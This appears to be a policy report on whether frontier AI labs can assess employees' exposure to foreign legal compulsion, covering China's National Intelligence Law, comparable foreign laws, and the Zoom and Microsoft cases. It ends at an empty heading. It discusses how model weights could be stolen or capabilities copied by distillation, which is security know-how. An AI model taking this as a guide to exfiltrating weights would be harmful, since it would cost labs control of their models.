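# Staff Exposed to Foreign Legal Compulsion as an Insider Risk at Frontier AI Labs

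## Who is exposed to foreign legal compulsion, and why frontier labs care

An engineer lives in California on a work visa and trains AI models for a large company. Her parents still live in the country where she is a citizen. That country's intelligence service can legally order any citizen to help it, and a citizen who refuses can go to prison. Nobody has approached her, but her employer still has to decide whether to give her access to its most valuable files. The decision is awkward because she has done nothing to raise suspicion.

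Foreign legal compulsion means a duty under another state's law to assist its intelligence or security services, backed by penalties that state can impose. The best-known source of such a duty is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. How much the duty matters for a particular person depends on her exposure, meaning the facts that let a state enforce it or pressure her, such as where she, her family and her property are, how she travels, and what contracts she has with the state. Exposure contributes to insider risk, the chance that someone with authorized access uses it to cause harm, willingly or not. The employers with the most to lose are frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

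### Four routes to the same harm

If the engineer hands over her employer's files, a legal order from her home country may have compelled her. An officer could serve the order when she flies home for a wedding, for example, and she would face prosecution if she refused. The order has much less force while she stays in California, because her home government cannot arrest her there. That government can still refuse to renew her passport, or fine her and collect the money from a flat she owns at home.

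A state can also pressure an employee without a legal order. Two officers might visit her parents, ask how their daughter is getting on in America, and mention her father's pension. The threat has no basis in statute and will never reach a court. The state can use this kind of extralegal pressure on anyone with relatives or property within its reach, including a person who gave up its citizenship years ago.

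A state with a large budget can also recruit people by offering money or a career, without family ties or any other hold over them. Anastasiia Mohylevets, relaying Reuters, describes a Chinese technology company's network of sham consulting and recruitment firms, which advertised on LinkedIn and Craigslist for former US government staff and AI researchers. Other offers are for open employment, which is not espionage. According to Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI*, an Emirati general proposed that the head of the Defense Digital Service, a technology team inside the Pentagon, move to Abu Dhabi with her whole staff to build AI for his defense ministry.

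The last route is loyalty. She may simply want the other state to win, and in that case she might volunteer.

Only the order is foreign legal compulsion, though in practice cases often mix the routes. An officer can cite the law to an employee's parents while offering her a professorship, and she may say afterwards that she had no choice when she accepted because of the professorship. The difference matters to an employer because questions about family, property and travel can reveal that a person is open to an order or to pressure, but they reveal next to nothing about greed or conviction.

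All four routes also assume that the person knows what she is doing, but she may not. A former FBI counterintelligence operative told Fortune that an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets and may instead begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app (Ma, 2026).

### What an insider can take

A trained AI model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Finding these numbers through training takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying them takes no longer than copying any other file of the same size. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone.

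Whoever has the copy and enough chips can run the model. The lab cannot disable the copy, because it runs on the holder's machines without contacting the lab. The holder can duplicate it again or train it further until it no longer refuses the requests the lab taught it to refuse. The loss shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one, and the lab can speed that up only by building a newer model.

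Weights are in one respect the easiest of a lab's secrets to guard, because a computer can detect a terabyte leaving the building. A better training method may fit into a paragraph, and an engineer who has understood it can carry it out in her head without leaving a record in any log. Plans and conversations are also valuable to a rival government. US prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer, arrested in the autumn of 2026, of planting a listening device in a company conference room.

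Some copying requires no insider. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, David Feith lists distillation alongside hacking and insider compromise. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Feith argues that with enough answers, an adversary may reproduce important capabilities without access to the weights. This limits what staff vetting can achieve, since even a lab whose employees were all trustworthy could lose a good deal through its public service.

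### Nationality, citizenship status and national origin

People discussing this subject tend to confuse three legally distinct facts about a person. Nationality is the state a person belongs to, citizenship status is their immigration standing in the country where they work, and national origin is the country or ancestry they come from.

A man might be born in Shanghai, move to Vancouver at eight, become a Canadian citizen and then work in San Francisco with a green card. His nationality is Canadian, his citizenship status in the United States is lawful permanent resident, and his national origin is Chinese. An American export lawyer, a border officer and a discrimination lawyer would each correctly start from a different one of these facts.

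His employer can't tell from any of the three labels whether anyone can put pressure on him. The labels are the same whether his whole family left with him and he has not been back since, or his mother returned to Shanghai when she retired, but his exposure is very different in the two cases. A colleague born in Ohio whose wife's parents live in Shanghai may be more exposed than he is, though the colleague would look like no risk on a form. Nationality does matter, because some laws bind only citizens, but people usually try to infer more from it than whether those laws apply.

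### How many people the question touches

*Voices of Innovation*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that 70 percent of 217 top AI researchers at US institutions were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Writers on AI talent quote this figure more than any other. The 217 each ranked in the top 100 on at least one of three measures, which were AI papers published between 2010 and 2021, citations, and h-index, a score that combines publications and citations. The foreign-born or foreign-educated group included 50 people from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan.

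That category is wide. The researchers counted people whose CVs, LinkedIn profiles or similar sources indicated that they were born, went to high school or earned any degree abroad, so an American with a master's from Oxford could qualify. They left out doubtful cases and make no claim about anyone's immigration status. The sample is also a poor match for a frontier lab's staff. About three-quarters of the 217 held university posts while they were publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired by September 2022, when the researchers checked.

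MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's now-closed think tank, sampled authors at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and took the country of a person's first degree as their origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that, in the 2019 sample, 31 percent of researchers at US institutions had taken that degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in India and Europe. For the 2022 conference, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that people of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 percent of top researchers at US institutions. The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives the split as 38 percent Chinese and 37 percent American. The share with a foreign first degree therefore fell from 69 percent to about 63 percent in three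 years, while the Chinese share rose by eleven points.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) gives that 38 percent a second meaning. It credits MacroPolo with finding that 38 percent of all researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China, and that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. Both numbers match a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* on one of the think tank's old web domains, but there is good reason to distrust that version. When MacroPolo closed, its staff announced that no new work would appear on the site, and an article there dated June 2020, *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, cites conference data from 2024. The Economist's count for NeurIPS 2025 also points the other way, so the 72 percent is best not relied on. City AM's *China overtakes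 UK in AI talent race* reports that, in The Economist's count, nearly 70 percent of researchers with a Chinese first degree had stayed in China.

Even the sound figures measure where people studied or were born, not whether they are exposed to foreign compulsion. Nobody has published a count of lab employees with close family in a state that could compel them, and the labs do not release breakdowns of their staff by nationality. Still, the figures show that a lab cannot treat the matter as a handful of special cases. If roughly a quarter to two-fifths of leading researchers at US institutions have roots in China alone, a rule barring all of them from sensitive work would exclude a large share of the people who do it.

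Most of them have also stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at US institutions at the time, and found that 87 were still at US institutions six years later. Ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest with freely downloadable weights, so even a small outflow can matter a great deal. The count suggests that most of these researchers are not temporary visitors who plan to take what they have learned back to China. But it doesn't measure what pressure anyone came under, and researchers who settle in the US may still have parents in China.

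### The hearing of July 2026 and the labs' own hiring

On July 21, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. A good part of it was about AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that if you work for China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, national security advisor in Donald Trump's first term, said that two decades of counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers inside American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that private companies were now among the main targets and that AI would change how agencies detect human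 spies.

The former officials testified about China's motives and about gaps in American defenses that they would like to see filled. In Defense One's account, none of them described a lab employee whom a foreign state had compelled. Their testimony is therefore weak evidence of how often compulsion happens, but fairly good evidence that people who used to run such defenses think the labs lack them. The White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI. Just Security notes that a June 2026 presidential memorandum lists help with vetting personnel as one form this may take. But there is still no dedicated counterintelligence program for AI like the one the government has ordered for quantum research.

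Frontier labs are already hiring for counterintelligence work. According to Revelio Labs workforce data compiled by Reuters and reported by Ma, Anthropic hired 9 people for such work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The counts are based on the job, not the person's previous employer, but some recruits come from intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring the company's own staff. A former director of the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on Anthropic's national security advisory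 council.

OpenAI had already tightened staff vetting by July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Anthropic came closest to naming exposure itself in the documents for its stock market listing in November 2026. Constantin quotes the company as saying that people using false identities have applied for its jobs, and also cites its warning that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. Lawyers write such filings to cover every risk they can think of, so the warning does not show that any employee has been pressured.

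### What a lab would have to judge

So the labs are hiring people to judge their colleagues, and past efforts to do this have a mixed record. Robert Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence while he spied for Moscow. An article in Lawfare recounts that routine monitoring did not catch him and that the FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means. Neither man was subject to Russian law or had parents in Moscow, so a check of foreign ties would have cleared both.

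Suspicion can also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. From 2018 on, US prosecutors brought well-publicized cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identify as Chinese said they felt the US government had racially profiled them. A lab that treats its own staff this way may lose people it needs. It may also make staff less willing to report being approached by a foreign government, and such reports are probably the most useful warning it could get.

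The engineer in California could tell her employer where her parents live, how often she visits, what she owns there and whether she has ever signed a contract with that government. Can a lab use such facts to judge each employee's exposure, without falling back on citizenship? And how much should it rely on these judgments, when it could try to arrange its systems so that no single employee can take the model weights?

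## China's National Intelligence Law and comparable laws elsewhere

People who want labs to judge staff by citizenship usually start with Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. US senators have relied on it in arguing that labs should exclude Chinese nationals. But Article 7 is only one of the law's 32 articles, and lawyers disagree about most of what it means for a Chinese citizen who lives in California.

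### What the Chinese text requires

China's legislature passed the law in June 2017 and amended it slightly in April 2018. The current text is the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017). Its only visible difference from the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017), an English translation of the original, is that two more government departments must help resettle people who have served the intelligence agencies. JETRO's Japanese translation, *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), was last updated in March 2026 and still gives the 2018 version.

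Article 14 lets the agencies invoke the duty in the course of lawful intelligence work by asking state organs, organizations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean anything from "request" to "demand", and English-language sources translate it differently. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) uses "demand". The Federal Communications Commission's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), an order that cut off federal subsidies for equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, uses "request".

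Tanner, a specialist in Chinese policing, saw the law as a shift from defense to offense. The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 had obliged citizens to help stop spying on China, while the new law obliged them to help China collect its own intelligence, which Article 10 allows at home and abroad. The law doesn't define intelligence work, and Article 2 ties it to economic and social development, among many other things, so the law would easily cover a request for an AI company's training methods.

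Several clauses protect the individual. Article 7 calls for support "according to law". Under Article 8, intelligence work must respect human rights and people's lawful interests, and Article 19 forbids officers to exceed or abuse their powers. Article 27 lets anyone report an abuse, requires the authorities to investigate and reply, and bans retaliation, but such a report comes after the abuse has happened. Tanner found no clause that lets a person refuse to answer questions or decline to help, and no procedure for suspending an improper demand while someone reviews it.

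The penalties are lighter than the law's reputation suggests. Under Article 28, an agency can recommend that an employer discipline someone who obstructs intelligence work, or the police or state security can issue a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days without court approval. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, prosecution follows, and China's Criminal Law sets a maximum of three years in prison for nonviolent obstruction of state security work if it causes serious consequences. Tanner noted that the law neither defines obstruction nor distinguishes it from a mere failure to help, so it is unclear whether simply refusing counts. The amendment did not resolve this.

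For an American employer, the secrecy rule may matter more than the duty to help. Article 29 provides the same penalties for leaking state secrets about intelligence work. An engineer who tells her lab's security team that an intelligence officer has approached her could therefore break Chinese law by making the report the lab most wants.

Article 12 also allows agencies to set up "cooperative relationships" with individuals. Other articles reward people who help, with commendations for major contributions, protection for them and their close relatives, and compensation for property they lose.

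The Counter-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023, is more explicit. When state security officers investigate espionage, Article 32 requires people to supply information truthfully and forbids them to refuse. Someone who knows of another person's espionage crime and withholds evidence faces up to ten days' detention and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, or prosecution in serious cases. The legislature left an explicit ban on refusal out of the Intelligence Law, which favors the narrower reading of Article 7, but this may do little to help an engineer visiting her parents. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, explains that the revised Counter-Espionage Law protects any documents or data related to national security, without clearly defining the national interests at stake. An officer could therefore probably describe almost any conversation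 about the engineer's work as a counter-espionage inquiry.

China also restricts people who have held sensitive posts. According to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), anyone with access to classified information now needs approval to travel overseas, and this restriction can continue after they leave the job. A researcher who once worked in a Chinese defense laboratory may therefore have obligations that a classmate who went straight to Stanford never had.

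### Whether the duty follows a citizen abroad

Nothing in the law confines it to Chinese territory. The FCC order emphasizes this, drawing on the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), which points out that China's National Security Law and Cybersecurity Law do contain geographic limits. This is weaker support than it looks, because the firm read an English version of the law literally and disclaimed any attempt to interpret it under Chinese domestic law. Still, Carlsson agrees with respect to individuals, concluding that the duty attaches to citizenship and so covers citizens who live abroad.

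Beijing has not really denied this. According to the Financial Times, Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said in 2019 that organizations and citizens must assist national intelligence work, but that China asks companies to "strictly abide by local laws" when they operate abroad. That assurance is about companies and does not cover an engineer who works for an American one.

China might be able to punish her for refusing, because its Criminal Law applies to crimes its citizens commit abroad. But the authorities may choose not to pursue an ordinary citizen's offense abroad if the maximum sentence is three years or less, as it is for non-violent obstruction. She would face a real threat of arrest only if she traveled to China. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned firms about a more immediate risk, that Chinese security laws may compel the Chinese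 nationals they employ inside China.

Article 7 uses the ordinary word for citizen, so it does not cover people who have given up Chinese citizenship. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired*, a 2024 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes Article 7 as binding "all Chinese everywhere", which is wrong if that includes Chinese Americans. China's Nationality Law does not recognize dual nationality, and people who settle abroad and naturalize there by choice automatically lose their Chinese nationality.

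But officials do not always respect that line. Carlsson cites the case of Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen and bookseller imprisoned in China. Chinese authorities said he had taken back his Chinese citizenship. She also notes that Chinese leaders describe who is Chinese in terms of ancestry and bloodline as well as passports. Some newer laws do not depend on citizenship. According to Pieke, Sprick and Ahl (2026), the Ethnic Unity and Progress Law of 2026 applies to people abroad, including non-Chinese people, whom Beijing accuses of undermining China's unity.

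### Whether anyone can refuse

The fullest argument on this point concerned Huawei, which wanted to show American regulators that Beijing could not force it to spy. It commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a large Chinese law firm. The opinion concluded in 2018 that Chinese law did not empower the authorities to make the company plant backdoors in its equipment. The legal scholar Gu Bin made a similar argument in the Financial Times. *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019), a hostile reply in The Diplomat, quotes him as calling Article 7 "often misunderstood".

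Donald Clarke, who teaches Chinese law at George Washington University, responded to Zhong Lun in 2019. He said the lawyers might be right about what the law says, but he objected to their assumption that its text constrains the state. Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, quotes him as saying that Chinese courts "are an arm of the state" and are not meant to check it. Huawei commissioned a rebuttal that cited China's Administrative Procedure Law, a public database of millions of cases in which companies had challenged official acts, and Premier Li Keqiang's statement that China had not asked and would not ask its companies to spy on other countries.

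Clarke's argument is stronger. Millions of lawsuits show that Chinese companies do sue government bodies, but Reynolds's account of the rebuttal mentions no successful suit against an intelligence agency, which would be far better evidence. Pieke and colleagues describe a legal system in which party commissions direct the courts, the prosecutors and the security organs, so a judge who blocked an intelligence request would be defying the body that coordinates his own work. Huawei's experts were also not especially independent. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that Zhong Lun's managing partner is also a deputy party secretary. Huawei had presented a review by the London firm Clifford Chance as further independent legal advice, but the review carried a disclaimer that it was not an opinion on how Chinese law applies.

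The FCC sided with the critics in 2020. It found that Article 7 was broad enough to compel Huawei and that the company's narrower reading could not bind the Chinese government. The decision also relied on the FCC's finding that Huawei could be pressured outside the law, through subsidies, threats and party influence.

If Clarke is right that the party can press people regardless of the statute, the statute is poor evidence of how much pressure anyone faces. Jeremy Daum, who founded the translation site China Law Translate, makes this point in his 2024 essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*. He thinks critics overread the text, but that a milder reading offers little reassurance because officials can pressure people without relying on the law. Carlsson agrees that the law changed little in practice for Chinese citizens, because they could hardly have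 refused the security services before 2017 either. Her most important conclusion for a lab is that citizenship matters less in practice because the state can reach people through family and property in China, so the lack of a Chinese passport is no reliable protection.

The law's text still has some effect. An officer can cite it, and it probably makes refusal feel more dangerous to a person who has never read Article 28. The secrecy duty it imposes also makes it riskier for her to ask her employer for help.

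### Exit bans and pressure on relatives

Carlsson, writing eight years after the law took effect, cites no case in which Chinese officers invoked Article 7 against a named citizen abroad. Such requests would be secret, so the lack of a cited case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. There is much better evidence about the methods China uses on people abroad, mostly from its pursuit of fugitives and dissidents.

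Since 2014, the Ministry of Public Security has run Operation Fox Hunt to bring back officials and others it accuses of corruption or economic crime. Pieke and colleagues cite a 2019 official commentary, issued by the party's discipline department, that ranks the methods for doing this, with extradition as the ideal. The alternatives include repatriation, prosecution abroad, "persuasion" and "unconventional methods", a term the commentary uses for kidnapping people or luring them to a place where China can seize them.

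Chinese officials often use relatives to persuade their targets. In 2017, they had the 82-year-old father of Xu Jin, a former official from Wuhan, flown to New Jersey to urge his son to return to China. A federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men in 2023 for their part in the campaign against Xu.

China can also impose exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country. The target may learn of the ban only at the airport. Under Article 33 of the revised Counter-Espionage Law, the state security authorities can impose one on a Chinese citizen who might harm national security after leaving, and on anyone they suspect of espionage. Other laws allow bans over unsettled court cases and debts. The scholars Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen counted 128 foreigners, including 29 Americans, whom China had barred from leaving between 1995 and 2019.

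Victor and Cynthia Liu are two of the best-known Americans to have been barred from leaving China. The brother and sister flew there with their mother in 2018. The authorities detained her and kept the siblings in the country for about three years. The siblings said this was meant to force the return of their father, a former bank official wanted for fraud. China had no criminal case against either sibling, and neither owed it any duty as a citizen.

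These cases show that China will use a relative to pressure someone abroad, but in both it wanted a fugitive back. The case of Ismayil Osman, a Uyghur living in the Netherlands, is closer to intelligence work. He told Amnesty International that in 2014, three years before the Intelligence Law existed, Chinese police telephoned him from his brother's home in Xinjiang and threatened to take the brother away unless Osman informed on other Uyghurs.

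Officers could put the same pressure on an AI engineer's parents, but it is uncertain whether they would. A state that wants the engineer's cooperation for years has reason to be gentler than one that wants a fugitive to return quickly, and a threat could push her to go to the FBI.

### Laws in Australia, Britain, Russia and the United States

Australia and the United States, like China, have laws that can compel people to help with intelligence. A lab that excluded citizens of every foreign state with such a law would have to exclude Australians, and a lab in Berlin would also have to exclude Americans. These laws differ in whom the state can order to help, what it can demand and who can block the order.

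| Law | Whom it reaches | What help it covers | Secrecy | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, National Intelligence Law (2017) | Organizations and citizens | Any "necessary" support | Detention or prosecution for leaks | Complaint to the authorities afterwards |
| Australia, Assistance and Access Act (2018) | Communications providers; individuals in some cases | Technical help, or access to a computer under warrant | Prison for revealing a notice | Ministers, magistrates and courts, depending on the order |
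| Britain, Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | Telecommunications operators, some of them abroad | Carrying out warrants and keeping the capability to do so | Ban on revealing notices and warrants | A minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve |
| Russia, Law on the Federal Security Service (1995) | Organizations; individuals by consent | Broad assistance, with extra duties for telecoms firms | Covert cooperation | Weak in practice |
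| United States, FISA section 702 (as amended in 2024) | Communications service providers and their employees | Collecting the communications of foreigners abroad | Providers must protect the secrecy of the collection | A special court approves the program and hears challenges |

The Australian act alarmed software developers, who feared that the government could order a single programmer to build a backdoor and hide it from their employer. The act's notices go to a "designated communications provider", a term that on its face could include an individual. The government said it would serve notices on companies, not their employees, and in 2020 the country's independent monitor of security legislation recommended writing that into the act. Under a separate power, authorities with a warrant for a particular computer can order a named person who knows the system, including an employee of its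 owner, to help them access it. Refusal can lead to prison. An Australian engineer can therefore be ordered individually to help access a specific computer, but not to gather whatever might interest the state.

British notices are addressed to operators and can require a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. The company may not reveal the notice, but it knows what its employees are doing to help it comply. This avoids what worries a lab most about compulsion, which is an order that an employee has to hide from it.

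Russia is the hardest case for judging staff exposure by statute. The law on the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic security agency, requires organizations to assist it and telecoms companies to install its equipment. For individuals, Article 19 lets the service enlist people *with their consent*, openly or in secret. On paper, a Russian engineer is therefore freer to refuse than a Chinese one, but few security officers would conclude that her parents in Russia are any safer from pressure. Case law also suggests that the written safeguards offer little protection. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that the security services had direct technical access to phone networks and did not have to show operators a court's authorization.

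Under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the definition of a service provider includes the provider's officers and employees. In 2024 Congress widened it to cover other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A German cloud company with an American engineer could reasonably ask whether the US government might approach her alone. But Section 702 has a much narrower purpose than China's law. A directive can require help in collecting the communications of foreigners outside the United States, and there is no obvious basis for using one to make someone copy her employer's model weights.

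A company can also challenge a secret directive in court and win. In 2022, the special court that oversees the program ruled that one unnamed company, which had refused a directive, did not meet the definition of a provider. An appeals panel agreed the next year. Congress then changed the definition, so the victory did not last. No company is known to have won a comparable challenge in China.

### What a statute tells an employer about one person

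A lab can learn from these laws whether a state claims a duty from its citizens, what the penalty for refusing is, and whether citizens may talk about it. Secrecy rules should shape how the lab handles reports. If an employee's home country makes it an offense to tell the security team, the lab can offer her a lawyer of her own, let very few people see the record, and avoid asking for details she doesn't need to give.

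But the law applies equally to every Chinese citizen, so it adds nothing to what a lab can infer about a person's exposure from her nationality. An engineer with no family or property left in China has the same Article 7 duty as a colleague who spends each winter with his parents in Chengdu.

A lab also cannot tell from a statute whether an intelligence service has noticed a person, whether it wants anything she can reach, or what she would do if an officer asked. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes the 2017 law as the first official authorization of intelligence work in the People's Republic, but the country had already been running agents for decades. Anyone its intelligence services could pressure in 2016 was therefore exposed before Article 7 existed.

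## Staff working inside the compelling state: Zoom and Microsoft

Chinese police can reach an engineer who works in Hangzhou on any day, but they can reach a colleague doing the same work in California only if she flies home. Zoom and Microsoft both relied on staff in China to help run systems in the United States. Zoom's case became public through a criminal complaint and Microsoft's through the press.

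### What Chinese agencies wanted from Zoom

Xinjiang Jin, a Chinese citizen also known as Julien Jin, joined Zoom in 2016 and led a security team in China. Part of his job was to deal with Chinese police and intelligence officers. In December 2020, US prosecutors charged him with conspiring to harass people and misuse their identifying information. The Justice Department's announcement, *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*, accuses him of helping to end at least four online meetings in 2020 that commemorated the Tiananmen Square massacre. Most of the organizers and participants were in the United States. The announcement also accuses him of giving Chinese authorities the names, email addresses and IP addresses of some users outside China.

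The fullest account is the Justice Department's *Amended Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrants*, which an FBI agent swore in April 2023. It quotes Jin's internal messages at length and describes how the Ministry of State Security, the police and the internet regulator demanded that Zoom stop meetings on certain political and religious subjects and identify the participants. By April 2020, according to Jin's messages, officials expected Zoom to be able to end an illegal meeting within one minute of a request. Jin told a colleague that this applied even to users in the United States who met to discuss Tiananmen. In other cases the Ministry of State Security preferred Zoom to leave a meeting running, and the FBI agent inferred that it wanted to watch.

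State security officers also asked Zoom to sign an agreement not to disclose their requests. Jin wrote that officers would let him check their identification but would not leave a copy. When Zoom's American lawyers told him to report Chinese requests to the compliance team in the United States, he complained that this broke the authorities' confidentiality rules.

Zoom already knew that displeasing the Chinese authorities could get its service blocked. They had blocked it without warning in September 2019 and restored it in November, after the chief executive flew in to meet officials and the company submitted a "rectification plan". Zoom's *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020) says that China also required an in-house contact for law enforcement requests, and that the company gave Jin the role that October.

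### How Jin got data after losing access

Until spring 2020, Jin could look up the accounts and meetings of users in the United States. After Zoom's chief legal officer withdrew that access from all staff based in China, Jin's colleagues in America began fetching the data for him. One senior employee suggested lending him a "remote" machine in the United States connected to Zoom's internal systems. On June 1, another sent him what appear to be the names, IP addresses and devices of everyone who had attended a Tiananmen commemoration the day before.

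The clearest example dates from June 3, when a former student leader in New York was due to host a commemoration. The host had set up one meeting room by mistake and had not given anyone its number. Before dawn in New York, an employee in San Jose opened the host's account at Jin's request and let Jin watch by screen share for about two minutes. The employee found nothing suspicious and referred Jin to the legal department. About two hours later, Jin sent the unused room's number to Zoom's compliance staff and said Chinese law enforcement had told him about the meeting. When the host opened the room, strangers joined it.

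Jin's alleged associates also fabricated reasons for Zoom to act. On June 4 they joined a commemoration with Islamic State flags as their profile pictures, then reported the flags as incitement to terrorism. Jin forwarded one of the pictures to his American colleagues, and the senior employee shut the meeting down.

The Justice Department says its investigation did not establish whether Jin passed on everything he obtained. One colleague sent him a spreadsheet of about 23,000 account and user IDs after the police asked about users in Xinjiang. Zoom says the data was anonymized and that it had no reason to believe Jin had shared it. In December 2020, the company estimated that Chinese authorities had received data on fewer than ten individual users based outside China.

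### What Zoom knew, and where the case stands

Zoom's statement mostly blames Jin, who it says tried to get around internal access controls. Human Rights Watch's *How Zoom Violated its Own Terms of Service* (2020) argues that the company gave in to Beijing to keep its access to the Chinese market. The messages in the complaint mostly support Human Rights Watch's account. In 2018, the senior employee in the United States told staff to move accounts linked to Tiananmen commemorations to a server with poor connections. In 2019, Jin emailed that employee and the chief executive about five accounts he had blocked with the local state security office. On June 4, 2020, the chief legal officer approved the first shutdown of that day's meeting, partly out of fear that China would block Zoom again.

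But Jin also misled the lawyers. He told a Chinese police officer that one planned meeting included users from the United States and Hong Kong, while he told Zoom's compliance staff that closing it would keep out users in China. He could do this partly because Zoom had a separate procedure for Chinese agencies. Its written policy required governments to submit formal legal requests, which a trust and safety team reviewed, but Chinese agencies telephoned or visited Jin's team.

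Zoom fired Jin, put other employees on leave and stopped selling its service directly in China. It limited what staff in China could access on its global production network and required its US legal department to approve the handling of every government request. It also announced an insider threat program to assess current and prospective employees. Chinese officials kept asking Zoom to act against meetings in 2021, but the FBI found no indication that Zoom complied.

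Jin has never stood trial. In 2023, the Justice Department's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged* announced that six police officers, two internet regulators and one other civilian had been charged alongside him, and said that all ten were still at large and probably in China. The US securities regulator closed its investigation of Zoom in July 2025 without recommending action. In its report for the quarter ending in April 2026, Zoom told investors that investigations by federal prosecutors in Brooklyn and Northern California were still open.

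### How close this comes to legal compulsion

The amended complaint does not describe any officer citing Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law to Jin, or threatening him or his family. When Zoom's lawyers asked for the paperwork behind the June 4 requests, Jin said there was none. Axios' *U.S. charges China-based Zoom employee for disrupting Tiananmen commemoration event* (2020) therefore went further than the evidence in treating the charges as proof that China could require local staff to hand over company data.

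It is also hard to tell how reluctant Jin was. He set up free premium accounts for police officers and invited one to visit the office. In the Justice Department's announcement, the acting US attorney in Brooklyn said Jin "willingly committed crimes", while the head of the national security division cited the Communist Party's "coercive power". Both descriptions may be right. Jin wrote to an American colleague, "We have to take care of both sides," and he seems to have believed that helping the agencies was good for Zoom's business.

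Still, no other publicly documented case comes closer to legal compulsion. Security officers went to an employee inside their own jurisdiction and told him to use his access at work on their behalf. They wanted him to keep this secret, even from his employer's American lawyers. Jin wrote that "we have to follow local law". The agencies threatened the company, whose service they could cut off, but they could also have detained him at any time. Neither an employee in that position nor an employer in San Jose can easily tell a request from an order.

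### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft had a similar problem on more sensitive systems. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that the company was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Only US citizens with security clearances could access the department's most sensitive data, so Microsoft hired Americans with clearances, known as "digital escorts", to enter the instructions that the engineers gave them over a video call.

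The escorts often knew much less than the engineers they supervised, and some were former military personnel with little coding experience. An escort who can't read a script can't tell whether it repairs a server or opens a back door. The arrangement satisfied a citizenship rule because an American was at the keyboard, but engineers within reach of China's security services still decided what the American typed. Jin's colleague in San Jose had been in much the same position as the escorts when sharing a screen with him.

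ProPublica exposed a vulnerability but did not identify an engineer who had used it to spy. Still, the arrangement had lasted nearly a decade, and the Pentagon had been poorly placed to judge the risk because a security plan Microsoft submitted to it did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. Microsoft confirmed that it had used similar escorts on a separate cloud service for other parts of the government.

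Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded within days that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for that work. *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) reports that in August the Pentagon announced an audit, opened an investigation, and called the arrangement a "breach of trust". The rule it issued in September was narrower than Hegseth's statement. It banned vendors from using personnel based in China on the department's systems and required them to record maintenance by other foreign engineers. In December 2025, Congress included a similar ban on people based in China and other adversary countries in the annual defense policy law.

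The September rule would bar an American living in Shanghai, while Hegseth's version would bar a German living in Munich. If the concern is that a hostile government can force someone to help it, the September rule addresses that risk much better.

### The Justice Department's data security rule

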